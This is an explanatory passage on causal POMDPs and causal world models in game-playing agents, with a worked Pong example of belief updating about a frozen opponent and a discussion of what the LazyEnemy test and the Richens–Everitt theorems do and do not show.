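Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study agents that have to work out for themselves what has changed. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state. A causal POMDP adds a causal graph of the state and treats possible changes as interventions on it. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the game is in state s and that shift σ has occurred. After each action a and new observation o′, it updates this belief:

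new b(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) · Σ b(s, σ) · T(s′ | s, a; σ).

O is 1 if the new state s′ fits the observation and 0 otherwise, T is the probability of reaching s′ under shift σ, and the sum runs over all previous states s. Shifts that predict the observations well gain probability.

An invented example shows how this could help in Pong. The agent initially assigns a 1% probability to the opponent being frozen. It then sees the ball move while the opponent's paddle stays still. This happens in 10% of steps with a working opponent and in every step with a frozen one, so each such step multiplies the odds that the opponent is frozen by ten. The probability rises to 9% after one step, 50% after two and 91% after three.

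The agent can then choose between the two policies in the earlier worked example. Using both cues returns nearly every shot from a working opponent. Against a frozen one, it returns only about 15%, if the ball is equally likely to arrive anywhere on the field. Using the ball alone returns about 95.5% in either case. If b is the probability that the opponent is frozen, the best achievable success rate is

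V(b) = max( 1 − 0.85b, 0.955 ).

The second policy becomes better once b exceeds about 5%, so the agent switches to the ball after a single motionless step. To detect the change, however, it needs a model of how the opponent normally responds to the ball.

V is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight lines that meet at a kink, where the slope increases. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the value of the best plan keeps this shape for any fixed number of future steps, even when the shift is unknown. Standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on this shape.

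The framework requires a correct causal model from the start and a list of the shifts that might occur. An agent that assigns zero probability to its opponent freezing will never infer that this has happened, however long the opponent's paddle stays still. Different shifts can also produce the same observations. If a fair coin starts landing heads three quarters of the time, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The paper develops the theory but doesn't test it on a game.

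### What follows for agents that play Pong

Agents can learn to win LazyEnemy, so an agent that fails it lacks at least one of three things: a correct model of what the ball does when the opponent stops, the knowledge that the opponent has stopped, or a policy that uses both. A causal module can supply at most the first, and even that doesn't help if the module can't change the agent's move, as in CausalNav.

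Researchers could find out which part is missing. They could first freeze the paddle inside the agent's world model and check whether the predicted ball still moves normally. If it does, they could train the agent to use an extra input that signals other changes, then use that input to signal a frozen opponent. If the agent still fails, the problem probably lies in how its policy uses the world model and the signal.

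Success on LazyEnemy wouldn't prove that an agent has a causal model, though. LazyEnemy is a single change, and an agent that relies only on the ball can handle it without a model of the opponent.

The causal model in Theorems 1 and 2 also doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. Richens and Everitt mean that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, so someone could in principle work out one from the other. In the lamp and gate game, a long table listing the best guess for every intervention would qualify, despite containing no graph. A PPO agent without a world model could also qualify if it were robust enough. Saying that an agent has "learned a causal model" therefore doesn't mean that it reasons about causes. Similarly, Richens and colleagues caution that their own theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to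 plan.

For the same reason, the theorems don't conflict with the finding that agents can excel at Pong even though new policies trained inside their frozen world models play badly. Those agents pursued one goal in one unchanged game, so they didn't meet the theorems' conditions of robustness to many shifts or success at many goals. The theorems also concern the information in the agent's policy, not the accuracy of a separate network that helped train it. If one of these agents were robust to a very wide range of shifts, its policy would have to contain a better model of Pong than its world model does.
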